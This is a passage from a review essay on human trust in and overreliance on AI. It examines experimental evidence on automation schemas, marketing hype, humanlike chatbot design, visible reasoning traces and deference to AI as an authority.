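*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments that suggest the opposite. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-ray images or containers at a fictional chemical plant, using recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. All learned that their helper was more than 90% reliable. Half then received ten correct recommendations. The other half received nine correct recommendations and, on the seventh case, an obviously wrong one, such as a full loan for an applicant with large debts and no job.

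People trusted the colleague more than the AI in every experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the colleague was 84.7 for loans, 82.6 for X-rays and 78.8 for chemicals, compared with 76.4, 65.7 and 66.8 for the AI. People also underestimated how reliable their helpers were. In the loan experiment, even participants whose helper had made no errors put its reliability at 86% on average, less than they had been told. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey suggest that people have an *imperfect* automation schema.

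The preference reversed when participants were asked whether they would want such a helper to make a decision about *them*. They preferred an AI or a decision support system over a human to judge their loan application. The machine heuristic might explain this, since an applicant has reason to worry about a loan officer's prejudices and may think a machine is fairer.

But the design makes overtrust hard to find. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey excluded everyone who followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the helper too much or had not been paying attention. That removed 77 of the 450 people who saw a wrong recommendation across the three experiments, or about 17%. Anyone who thought the helper could not be wrong would probably have been among those excluded.

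Another experiment, reported by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, partly explains why these results differ from Dzindolet's. People did a simulated X-ray task with support from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and they ranked the three in the same order for reliability. Dzindolet's students had compared a program with another student, who was as much a novice as they were. Both sets of results make sense if people expect a machine to be better than an amateur and worse than a professional.

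By that account, people's expectations of a chatbot depend a good deal on whom they would otherwise have asked. They may well expect it to answer a question about a tax rule better than a friend would, but perhaps not better than an accountant would.

### Aversion, appreciation and the effect of the task

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it performs at least as well as a human. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

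The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Dietvorst's participants turned against algorithms after watching them fail, whereas Logg's mostly judged advice without learning whether it was right. The perfect automation schema predicts this sequence, and also predicts that people will forgive a human more readily than a machine. *Beyond Mere Algorithm Aversion* (2024) describes several studies in which people judged a computer more harshly than a human for the same error. Yet in the experiments with loans, X-rays and chemicals, an obvious mistake reduced trust in the human about as much as trust in the machines, and the comparison of AI, expert and novice also found no difference in forgiveness. People do lower their opinion of a machine that fails, but it is doubtful that they usually judge it more harshly than they would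 a person.

People's expectations also depend on the task. English and colleagues cite research by Castelo and others (2019) in which people were about as willing to take financial advice from a computer as from a human, but much preferred a human for advice about dating. *Me vs. the machine?* asked 283 people whose advice they would want on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (an AI) to 100 (a human), with 50 meaning no preference. The average was 62.9. People leaned toward the AI only for technology and software (46.1), and leaned furthest toward a human for dating and relationships. The absence of a gap in Colombatto and Fleming's emotion task fits this pattern.

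The X-ray and chemical plant tasks both came down to estimating how much of an image was above a certain brightness or of a certain color, which one would expect people to leave to a machine. Yet the human's advantage in trust was 17 and 12 points in these tasks, compared with 8 for loans. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey think the stakes may explain why people trusted every helper less in these two tasks, since a missed cancer or a dangerous container is worse than a bad loan. Perhaps people also want a human involved when a mistake could kill someone, even if they think the machine is just as accurate. In the loan experiment, who the helper was affected trust but not perceived reliability.

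The studies also differ in timing. Dzindolet's students made their forecasts before they had seen any answers. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey asked for ratings after ten recommendations, and they had told everyone at the start that the helper was more than 90% reliable. By then participants had good reasons to think well of the human too, so the ratings no longer measured what they would have assumed about an AI that nobody had vouched for.

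## Does hype make people think AI cannot be wrong?

Hype, or public claims that exceed what a system can do, is a popular explanation for why people trust AI too much. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), a study of why people believe AI predictions about their own behavior, attributes misplaced trust to overhyped marketing, but the predictors it reports are people's attitudes to AI and their paranormal beliefs.

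For hype to cause overreliance, four things have to happen. Someone makes an exaggerated claim, people come across it, it raises their perceived accuracy, and they check less as a result. Once someone has made the claim, its effect depends on the other three steps:

fall in checking = share of people who meet the claim × rise in their perceived accuracy × fall in checking per point of perceived accuracy

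Suppose 40% of a chatbot's users see an advertisement that raises their estimate of its accuracy by 10 points, and each extra point makes them 0.5 percentage points less likely to check an answer. Checking across all users would fall by 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2 percentage points. Even a wildly exaggerated advertisement would have no effect on checking if any of the three numbers were zero.

Companies do make exaggerated claims about AI. The US Federal Trade Commission announced a crackdown on deceptive AI claims in 2024, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a $193,000 penalty for marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. But even that claim doesn't imply infallibility, since human lawyers make mistakes. Someone who fully believed it could still expect the chatbot to make mistakes, yet might stop checking its work, just as most clients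 don't check their lawyer's.

### A computer mouse with imaginary AI

The third step, from claim to belief, is the hardest to establish. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment that tested something close to it using "AI washing", which is marketing that overstates the AI in a product. Some computer mice, for example, are sold as "AI-assisted" because they have a button that opens a chatbot. In the experiment, 28 students, nearly all from science and technology fields, clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse.

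Each student did the task three times, and each time the researchers described the mouse differently: as having no support, as having predictive AI that corrected jerky movements, or as having AI that adjusted the cursor using signals such as heart rate. The order of the descriptions varied. The mouse never used AI and worked the same way each time. To make the story convincing, the researchers staged a connection error and had students rest a hand on a fake sensor.

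Before each round, students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other configurations, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The researchers then measured throughput, which combines speed and accuracy. It starts from the difficulty of each movement, which depends on the distance to the target, *D*, and its width, *W*:

difficulty = log₂(2*D*/*W*)

throughput = difficulty / time taken

A target 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second.

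| Description of the mouse | Expected performance (1–7) | Throughput (bits per second) | Wrong clicks | Perceived workload (0–100) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.0% | 39.2 | 83.2 |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.2% | 37.6 | 82.7 |
| AI using body signals | 5.64 | 5.60 | 9.0% | 35.7 | 73.3 |

The description had a large effect on students' expectations, accounting for 46% of the variation in their ratings (η² = 0.46) once stable differences between students were set aside. There were no reliable differences in the other four measures, though a sample of 28 could have missed small ones. In interviews, students nevertheless described the predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster", and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. None of them suspected a deception, even when asked.

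It is less clear that the word "AI" was responsible. A researcher had explained in some detail how the software would help, so the students had good reason to expect better results. Telling them the mouse had ordinary "motion-smoothing software" might have raised their expectations just as much, but the experiment didn't test this. An earlier study by Langer and others (2022), which von Felten and colleagues cite, did test the effect of the word itself. People thought a system was more complex and competent when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "computer", although in some contexts the "AI" label also lowered ratings of fairness and trust.

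The students were also predicting their own performance. A mouse doesn't give answers that can be right or wrong, so the experiment didn't measure perceived accuracy or whether the students checked answers.

### Earlier placebo and priming studies

Experiments with sham AI are modelled on placebo trials in medicine, where patients can feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) also tried to produce the reverse effect by describing the AI negatively. In their laboratory, 64 people saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it was. The researchers told them that in half of the trials an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels. Thirty-one of them had read that the system was "cutting-edge" and "reliable" and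 had improved people's performance, while the other 33 had read that it was "unreliable" and "risky" and had made people do worse.

Both groups expected the AI to help. On average, across estimates made before and after the task, people put their score at about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. Kloft and colleagues found that the negative description did not reliably change these expectations, and concluded that people are biased toward expecting AI to improve their performance.

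The finding of "no reliable effect" does not rule out a real one. On a seven-point question about overall performance, people who had read the negative description were about half a point less optimistic, and the data were compatible with anything from no difference to a full point. Only 27 of the 64 people fully believed that there was an AI.

An online follow-up suggests that some people had not taken in the description. Ninety people read the negative version and answered questions about it. Those who could continue even if they answered wrongly expected to get about 20 more letters right out of 200 with the AI. Those who had to answer every question correctly before continuing expected to get only about 3 more, which was indistinguishable from no benefit, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall. People probably read most advertisements even less carefully than a text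 an experimenter has asked them to read.

The implications for hype are unclear. People who expect an AI to help them after reading that it makes performance worse may have absorbed years of favorable publicity, which reading one paragraph in a laboratory can't undo. They may also have high expectations of machines in general, as Dzindolet's students did, or assume that researchers wouldn't test a useless device.

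People also believed favorable descriptions more often than unfavorable ones in an experiment by Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot had no motives, that it cared about its users, or that it would try to deceive them. Everyone then talked to it for about half an hour. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring believed the description, compared with 79% of those told it was neutral and 44% of those told it was manipulative. Those told it was caring also rated its mental health advice more highly.

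All three groups used the same software, with half the people in each using a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3 and half using a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The higher ratings may still have been partly deserved, because people who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively and got more positive replies. The descriptions also concerned the chatbot's motives, and someone can think that a chatbot means well but is often wrong.

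### Does publicity raise perceived accuracy?

In all these experiments, the researchers themselves described the system to the people using it. A direct test of hype would show randomly chosen people a real advertisement, news story or executive's claim, then ask them what share of the system's answers they think are correct. Very few studies have done this, so hype, the most popular explanation, has the least direct evidence.

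The closest evidence comes from experiments with news articles. For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026), Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger had 862 people in Germany read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than physicians did. People who read a version emphasizing the benefits of AI trusted it more than people who read one emphasizing its risks. But nobody read a neutral version, so the favorable article may have raised trust or the unfavorable one may have lowered it. In a second experiment, 868 people read a different article and then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Here the favorable article affected their opinion of the chatbot only indirectly, by making them less afraid. Silva Luna and colleagues call the effects modest. They also measured credibility, which includes perceived accuracy,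 but the direct effect they highlight is on trust.

People who read about impressive AI don't necessarily trust it much. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,491 American adults read short news extracts about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, including GPT-4 and an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and half read about scientific advances that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less than the other advances, especially in dating. Since everyone read about some advance, the experiment can't show whether the extracts made people trust AI more or less than they had before.

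*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) measured perceived accuracy. Some participants read an introduction saying that many people believe generative AI "will completely change journalism", then read an article about universal basic income. An AI label made the article seem less accurate, but the introduction reduced this effect. Hype therefore made people less suspicious of the labeled article, which is a much weaker effect than making them think AI cannot be wrong. Participants also judged only one article.

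The content of the publicity matters too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 people watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Trust in the models' output, on a seven-point scale, was 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. The companion video produced the least trust even though it made the grandest claims, describing language models as having agency and intentions. Advertising that makes AI sound alive may therefore not make people think it is more accurate.

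### From belief to checking

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed another 604 people one of the videos or no video, then gave them eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. People agreed with Theta 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video, but these differences were not reliable.

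The machine video did make people more alert to answers that contradicted themselves. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of such answers, compared with 62% across all four groups. So a message about AI can change how people respond to its answers, but the message that helped here plainly explained how the technology works.

Even when a message changes people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy, it may not change their behavior. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants received information about the accuracy of an AI that classified people as over or under 21. The information shifted their beliefs about how accurate its "over 21" recommendations were, but overall they revised their own judgments in response to the AI much as other participants did. Von Felten and colleagues cite a similar result from Leffrang and Mueller (2023), who found that calling an ordinary statistical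 model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how far they followed its advice.

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) found the same split among 365 people who chose between a large language model and a small, energy-efficient one. Those who chose the small model rated its quality lower but wrote similar prompts. Because participants chose their own model, the two groups may have differed to begin with.

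These were all brief exposures with little at stake. Someone who has heard for years that AI outperforms experts might behave differently, but a twenty-minute experiment can't test that.

### What the trends can show

If hype raises perceived accuracy, one might expect the two to have grown together. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the share of American adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI:

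| Survey | Heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% |
| August 2024 | 40% |
| June 2025 | 47% |
| February 2026 | 48% |

The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because Pew dropped a short description of AI from the question in 2026.

Yet trust in the information AI provides did not grow between Quinnipiac University's surveys in April 2025 and March 2026. This is weak evidence against the hype hypothesis, because nearly all of the increase in Pew's series came before June 2025, and Quinnipiac's surveys cover a period when that increase had almost stopped. To test the hypothesis against the earlier rise, researchers would need answers to the same question about accuracy from 2022 onward.

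Hearing a lot about AI is also different from hearing hype. In an analysis of 6,006 news articles reported by Marketing-Interactive (2026), the share of positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. Some of the people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI must have heard about court cases that AI had invented.

Even a perfectly matched pair of trends would not show whether hype makes people think AI cannot be wrong. If advertisements raised perceived accuracy by 10 points in a quarter of the population, and stories about errors lowered it by 10 points in another quarter, the average would not change. If the average had risen, hype would have been only one possible explanation. Others include wider use of chatbots and the systems' improved accuracy.

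### Overreliance without hype, and claims that are true

People can overrely on a machine without hype. Psychologists documented automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, long before the current publicity for AI. Students in Skitka's experiment followed most of their automated aid's wrong instructions, even though she had warned them that it could be faulty.

This doesn't rule out hype as a contributing cause today, since the same behavior can have more than one cause. The cockpit studies are also better evidence about what people do than about what they believe. Dzindolet's students did expect a computer program to do well before they had seen it work, and decades of computer advertising may have contributed to that.

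The other objection is that some strong claims about AI are now true, and believing a true claim is no mistake. Whether a true claim can be hype depends on the definition. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support, so a claim could be hype when someone made it and still turn out to be correct. If hype instead means claims that exceed what a system can do, a correct claim can't be hype.

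The German article described a real study, so readers who trusted AI more afterwards may have been responding sensibly to evidence. Suppose an article raises a reader's estimate of an AI system's accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the system is right 95% of the time, she now underestimates it by 5 points instead of 15. If it is right 70% of the time, her overtrust has grown from 10 points to 20.

A true claim reported without hype can also cause overtrust if people apply it too widely. Someone who reads that a chatbot answered patients' questions better than physicians did might wrongly conclude that it can reliably find legal precedents too.

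## Does humanlike design make people trust AI too much?

A chatbot's humanlike features could lead people to overestimate its accuracy even if they have never seen an advertisement for it. Chatbots hold conversations, refer to themselves as "I" and apologize for their mistakes, and some have a name, a face or a voice. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, designers choose these features, but anthropomorphism is something users do. A user may attribute feelings to a plain text box or see a chatbot with a human face as only software.

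The argument that humanlike design causes overtrust goes like this:

1. The system writes the way a person would.
2. Among people, it usually takes some understanding of a subject to talk about it sensibly, so users conclude that the system understands what it is writing about.
3. Someone who understands a subject is usually right about it, so users expect the system's answers to be correct.

Until recently, it was fairly safe to conclude that a fluent writer understood the subject. Descartes thought no machine could use words appropriately in every kind of situation, and he took that ability to be the only reliable outward sign of thought. Freire and colleagues call the habit of seeing a mind behind humanlike text "linguistic pareidolia", after pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. An older name is the ELIZA effect, after the program ELIZA, whose users credited it with far more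 understanding than its workings justified.

The step from understanding to accuracy is bigger, because everyone knows that people make mistakes. If the perfect automation schema is right, a system that seems more human should seem *more* likely to be wrong. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, also doubt that seeing a mind in a system is enough to make people rely on it. They note that humans have minds, yet there are many humans one would not ask to calculate a drug dose. They call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver of deference". In their account, it lets people think of an AI system as something that could make a judgment for them, but people hand over the judgment only if they also think the system is more capable or better informed than they are.

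The right prediction may depend on what kind of human the system resembles. In Rieger, Kugler and colleagues' X-ray experiment, people ranked the AI between experts and novices. If they rank chatbots the same way, seeming human should increase trust in a chatbot that comes across as an experienced doctor and reduce trust in one that comes across as a chatty friend.

Early evidence mostly suggested that human-likeness increases trust. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) cite studies, including one by Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in which people trusted self-driving vehicles more with humanlike features such as a name, a gender and a voice. They also cite de Visser and others (2016), who found that people's trust fell less after an error if the system seemed human. But a talking car was a novelty in 2014,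 and trusting a car to drive is different from believing a chatbot's answers. The car's humanlike features also changed several impressions at once, so people may have trusted it more because it seemed more intelligent, more caring or simply more pleasant.

### Intelligence, feeling and consciousness

Colombatto and colleagues tried to separate these impressions. They had 410 American adults answer 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The choices really came from people who had taken the test earlier and were right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants themselves.

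Before or after this task, participants answered questions about ChatGPT on scales from 1 to 100. One was about whether it had conscious experiences. Others were about how capable it was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten related to feeling, such as happiness, fear and guilt.

On average, people thought ChatGPT was fairly intelligent (59) and almost incapable of feeling (12). When its choice differed from theirs, they switched to its choice 58% of the time. People who thought it was more intelligent switched more often, while those who thought it was more capable of feeling switched slightly less often.

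People who think ChatGPT may be conscious do not seem to follow its advice more often. The correlation between attributing consciousness to it and taking its advice was −0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. A correlation that small accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people (0.10² = 0.01). The data were strong evidence against a positive relationship, but they didn't settle whether there was a negative one.

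Yet people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also tended to say they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of +0.25). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may express trust but act more cautiously. Alternatively, some people may tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would produce a positive correlation between the two ratings even if neither belief influenced the other. That habit would not affect their decisions about whether to switch, because these didn't involve a scale.

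These correlations don't show causation, because the researchers did not vary how intelligent or conscious ChatGPT seemed. Someone who likes new technology might both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and take its advice. People who had just taken a lot of its advice might also have rated it as intelligent to justify taking it. The second explanation is less likely, because the average intelligence rating was about the same whether people gave it before or after the task.

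The result for intelligence is also less informative than it looks, because the ten states that made up the intelligence rating included "knowing" and "memory". When the task is to recall populations, saying that ChatGPT knows a lot is nearly the same as saying that its answers will be right. So the correlation may show little more than that people tend to take advice they expect to be good.

### An experiment in six countries

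To find out whether human-likeness causes trust, researchers have to vary the design and see whether trust changes. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) did this in two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*.

In the first, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it humanlike, 90% intelligent and 75% conscious. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, people mostly wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). But fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Apparently, many people will agree that a chatbot is conscious if researchers suggest it in a questionnaire, but few bring it up themselves.

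The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. It varied two aspects of the chatbot independently:

- **Design characteristics.** The humanlike version had a human emoji, a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), an informal tone and replies that varied in speed and length. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, consistent replies.
- **Conversational sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to the facts and the task.

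Each change alone raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and both together raised them by 0.39. Neither had a significant effect on how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. This counts against the argument that human-likeness makes people credit a system with understanding, and so with accuracy.

Humanlike design also did not increase trust in the sample as a whole. The researchers measured trust partly with a game in which each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times the points sent and decided how many to return. Someone who sent 60 points would finish with 130 if the chatbot returned 90 of its 180, but with only 40 if it returned nothing. Participants sent practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike chatbots, and further tests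 ruled out all but small differences.

This game measures whether people expect the chatbot to treat them fairly, which has little to do with perceived accuracy. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximize its own points, so someone who thought it was always factually correct but entirely selfish should have sent nothing. The researchers also asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, which is more relevant, and they report no significant overall increase in self-reported trust either. But participants had only made small talk with it about food for four minutes, so they had little information to judge.

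Schimmelpfennig and colleagues highlight changes in self-reported trust in two countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased trust. In Japan, people reported less trust in the version that had humanlike design characteristics but not the sociable manner. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But Japanese participants did not find even the most humanlike version significantly more human than the least humanlike one, so it is unclear whether human-likeness lowered their trust. Participants in Germany and the United States did find the most humanlike version more human, but the researchers do not highlight a change in trust in either country.

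These national differences could be partly due to chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues estimated 108 effects, one for each combination of six countries, three humanlike versions and six outcomes. If none of the effects were real, about five would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Each estimate came from comparing groups of only about 100 people, and the researchers warn against drawing definite conclusions about individual countries.

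### Avatar, name and tone

Each version in that experiment changed several features together, so the experiment can't show which ones made the chatbot seem human. Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied three of them separately in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a numbered bot name, and a friendly or impersonal writing style.

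The friendly style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo raised them by 0.20. The name made no difference. None of the three reliably changed cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, or affective trust, which is based on its warmth and goodwill. People who saw the adviser as more human still trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

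Reani and colleagues conclude that seeing the adviser as human increases trust, and that design features affect trust by changing how human it seems. But their analysis relies on people's own ratings of how human the adviser seemed, and these differed mostly for reasons other than the design. For example, someone who likes chatbots may rate one as both more human and more trustworthy.

The lack of an effect on trust doesn't prove them wrong either, because the changes in design were too weak to test the idea. Suppose the whole relationship between human-likeness and cognitive trust were causal. Given how widely the ratings varied, each extra point of human-likeness would then add about 0.21 points of trust (0.39 × 0.88 / 1.64, where the last two numbers are the standard deviations of trust and human-likeness). The expected effect of the friendly style would be:

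0.29 × 0.21 ≈ 0.06 points of trust

In a sample of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.06 points. Even if human-likeness does create trust, a designer who changes a text chatbot's photo, name or tone may change its human-likeness too little to affect trust much. A realistic voice might have a larger effect, but none of these experiments used one.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues changed the chatbot's behavior much more. They instructed it to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of a trait, and 115 people, mostly students, talked to different versions about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers varied warmth and competence for about half the participants, and cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing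 the feeling) for the others. The table shows how much ratings rose, on seven-point scales, between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Trait the researchers increased | Human-likeness | Trust | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Competence | No reliable change | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No reliable change | No reliable change |

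Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but it didn't make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human without increasing trust. So trust can change separately from how human the chatbot seems, which should not happen if trust simply followed from seeing the chatbot as a person.

Warmth made people think the chatbot was somewhat more competent, as the argument for overtrust predicts. But nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came from the step between minimal and medium warmth, so people may have disliked a cold chatbot rather than been won over by a very friendly one. The chatbot also wrote its replies live, so the warmer versions may have given fuller or more helpful answers. Cognitive empathy may have improved the answers too, since a chatbot that understands what someone is asking can give a better answer.

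In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) prepared the chatbot's answers in advance. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. For the warm version, they had the neutral answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could check the answers online, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

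People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a humanlike manner can cause overreliance. The difference in manner was not extreme, since people rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, versus 5.7 for the warm one).

The effect on perceived accuracy is less clear, because the experiment measured which answer people chose, not how likely they thought the chatbot was to be right. Yazan and colleagues suspect that warmth influences people without their noticing, perhaps when they are unsure. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

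### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now show text that looks like thinking, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Language models generate this text because the intermediate steps tend to improve the final answer. Some products display it in full, while others show a summary or a label such as "analysing".

Lack and colleagues argue that reasoning traces make people believe a mind that understands produced the answer. A trace may include a sentence about reconsidering the evidence and revising an earlier assumption, as a careful person might when describing a change of mind. Yet studies have found that traces do not always reflect how the model arrived at its answer. A reader who takes a trace as a record of real deliberation might conclude that the system is competent in general, including at tasks they have never seen it perform. Lack and colleagues do not test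 this argument.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured something close to perceived accuracy. They recruited high school graduates and showed each one eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian university entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. Each group had about 25 people.

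| What people saw with the answer | All answers judged correct | Correct answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Since half of the answers were correct, overtrust was about 7 percentage points without any explanation and 14.5 points with the reasoning trace. This increase supports Lack and colleagues less than it appears to, because all of it came from people accepting more correct answers. They accepted wrong answers just as often with the trace as without it, so the trace raised overtrust without raising overreliance.

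Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, which doesn't fit well with their own figures. If people had been impressed by text that merely looked like thinking, they should have accepted more wrong answers too. It seems more likely that they found the content somewhat useful, since they had studied these subjects at school and could follow some of the steps. But the groups were so small that even the overall difference of 7 points could be due to chance.

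When people said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it had not. They may have found the trace helpful because they believed the answer, so the difference doesn't show that the trace persuaded them.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that agreement with an AI rose slightly, from 88.7% to 90.7%, when people could see extensive reasoning. In a later phase, participants had relevant information about "personality fit" that they knew the AI lacked. This should have given them more reason to overrule it, but extensive reasoning still raised agreement, from 77.3% to 81.7%. Brief reasoning had about the same effect.

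These experiments compared showing people reasoning with showing them none, so they can't establish whether the reasoning's resemblance to human thought made a difference. Researchers could test that by giving everyone the same steps, written for some people as first-person reflections with doubts and corrections, and for others as a bare list of calculations. If perceived accuracy rose only for people who read the reflections, that would be good evidence for Lack and colleagues' argument.

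### Which human traits matter for perceived accuracy?

People can think highly of an AI system's ability while hardly seeing it as a person. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with a panel from an "AI Assistant" beside it. On seven-point scales, participants rated the assistant an average of 5.4 for ability but 2.6 for being like a person.

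People who thought the assistant was more intelligent also rated its ability more highly. Once the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more humanlike were more likely to think it had their interests at heart, but they didn't rate its ability more highly. These are correlations, and "intelligent" and "able" mean almost the same thing, but the results fit the experiments in which making a chatbot more humanlike did little or nothing to raise its perceived competence.

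When people anthropomorphize AI, how much intelligence they attribute to it appears to be related to how accurate they think it is, while attributing feeling and consciousness seems to matter little. Attributing intelligence arguably isn't anthropomorphism, since people can call a chess program intelligent without thinking of it as human.

It may be hard to make an AI assistant seem intelligent by adding a few visible features. Mao and colleagues randomly varied whether an assistant performed one function or three, and whether it gave a short explanation under the heading "Why this analysis". People noticed the extra functions, but a quarter of those shown the explanation later said there hadn't been one. Neither change reliably made the assistant seem more intelligent or trustworthy.

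A humanlike manner might still lead people to rely on a chatbot for reasons other than its accuracy. In an earlier survey by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, *Personality over Precision* (2025), 173 Americans rated their agreement with a statement that they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect or misleading information". People who used both every day averaged 3.5 out of 5, while those who used only Google daily averaged 2.7. The statement combined a preference, a reason for it and a drawback, so some people may have been agreeing only that they preferred ChatGPT. But anyone who meant the whole statement would be knowingly accepting a less accurate source because it is humanlike, and telling them that chatbots make mistakes would probably not change their mind.

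## Do people defer to AI as a technical authority?

People routinely accept answers they could not have worked out themselves, such as a surveyor's assessment of a house. Someone who considers an AI system intelligent may defer to it in the same way, as a technical authority. But people use "authority" to mean three different things, and each meaning leads to a different prediction about who will defer.

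| Kind of authority | Why someone accepts the answer | Who should defer most | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior knowledge | They think the system is more likely to be right than they are | People who know little about the task or feel unsure | Evidence that the system is no better than they are |
| Endorsement by an institution | A hospital, court or employer has adopted the system | People who trust the institution, whatever their own skill | News that nobody tested the system |
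| Position of command | They feel obliged to comply | People low in a hierarchy, or with someone watching | Being told that the decision is theirs |

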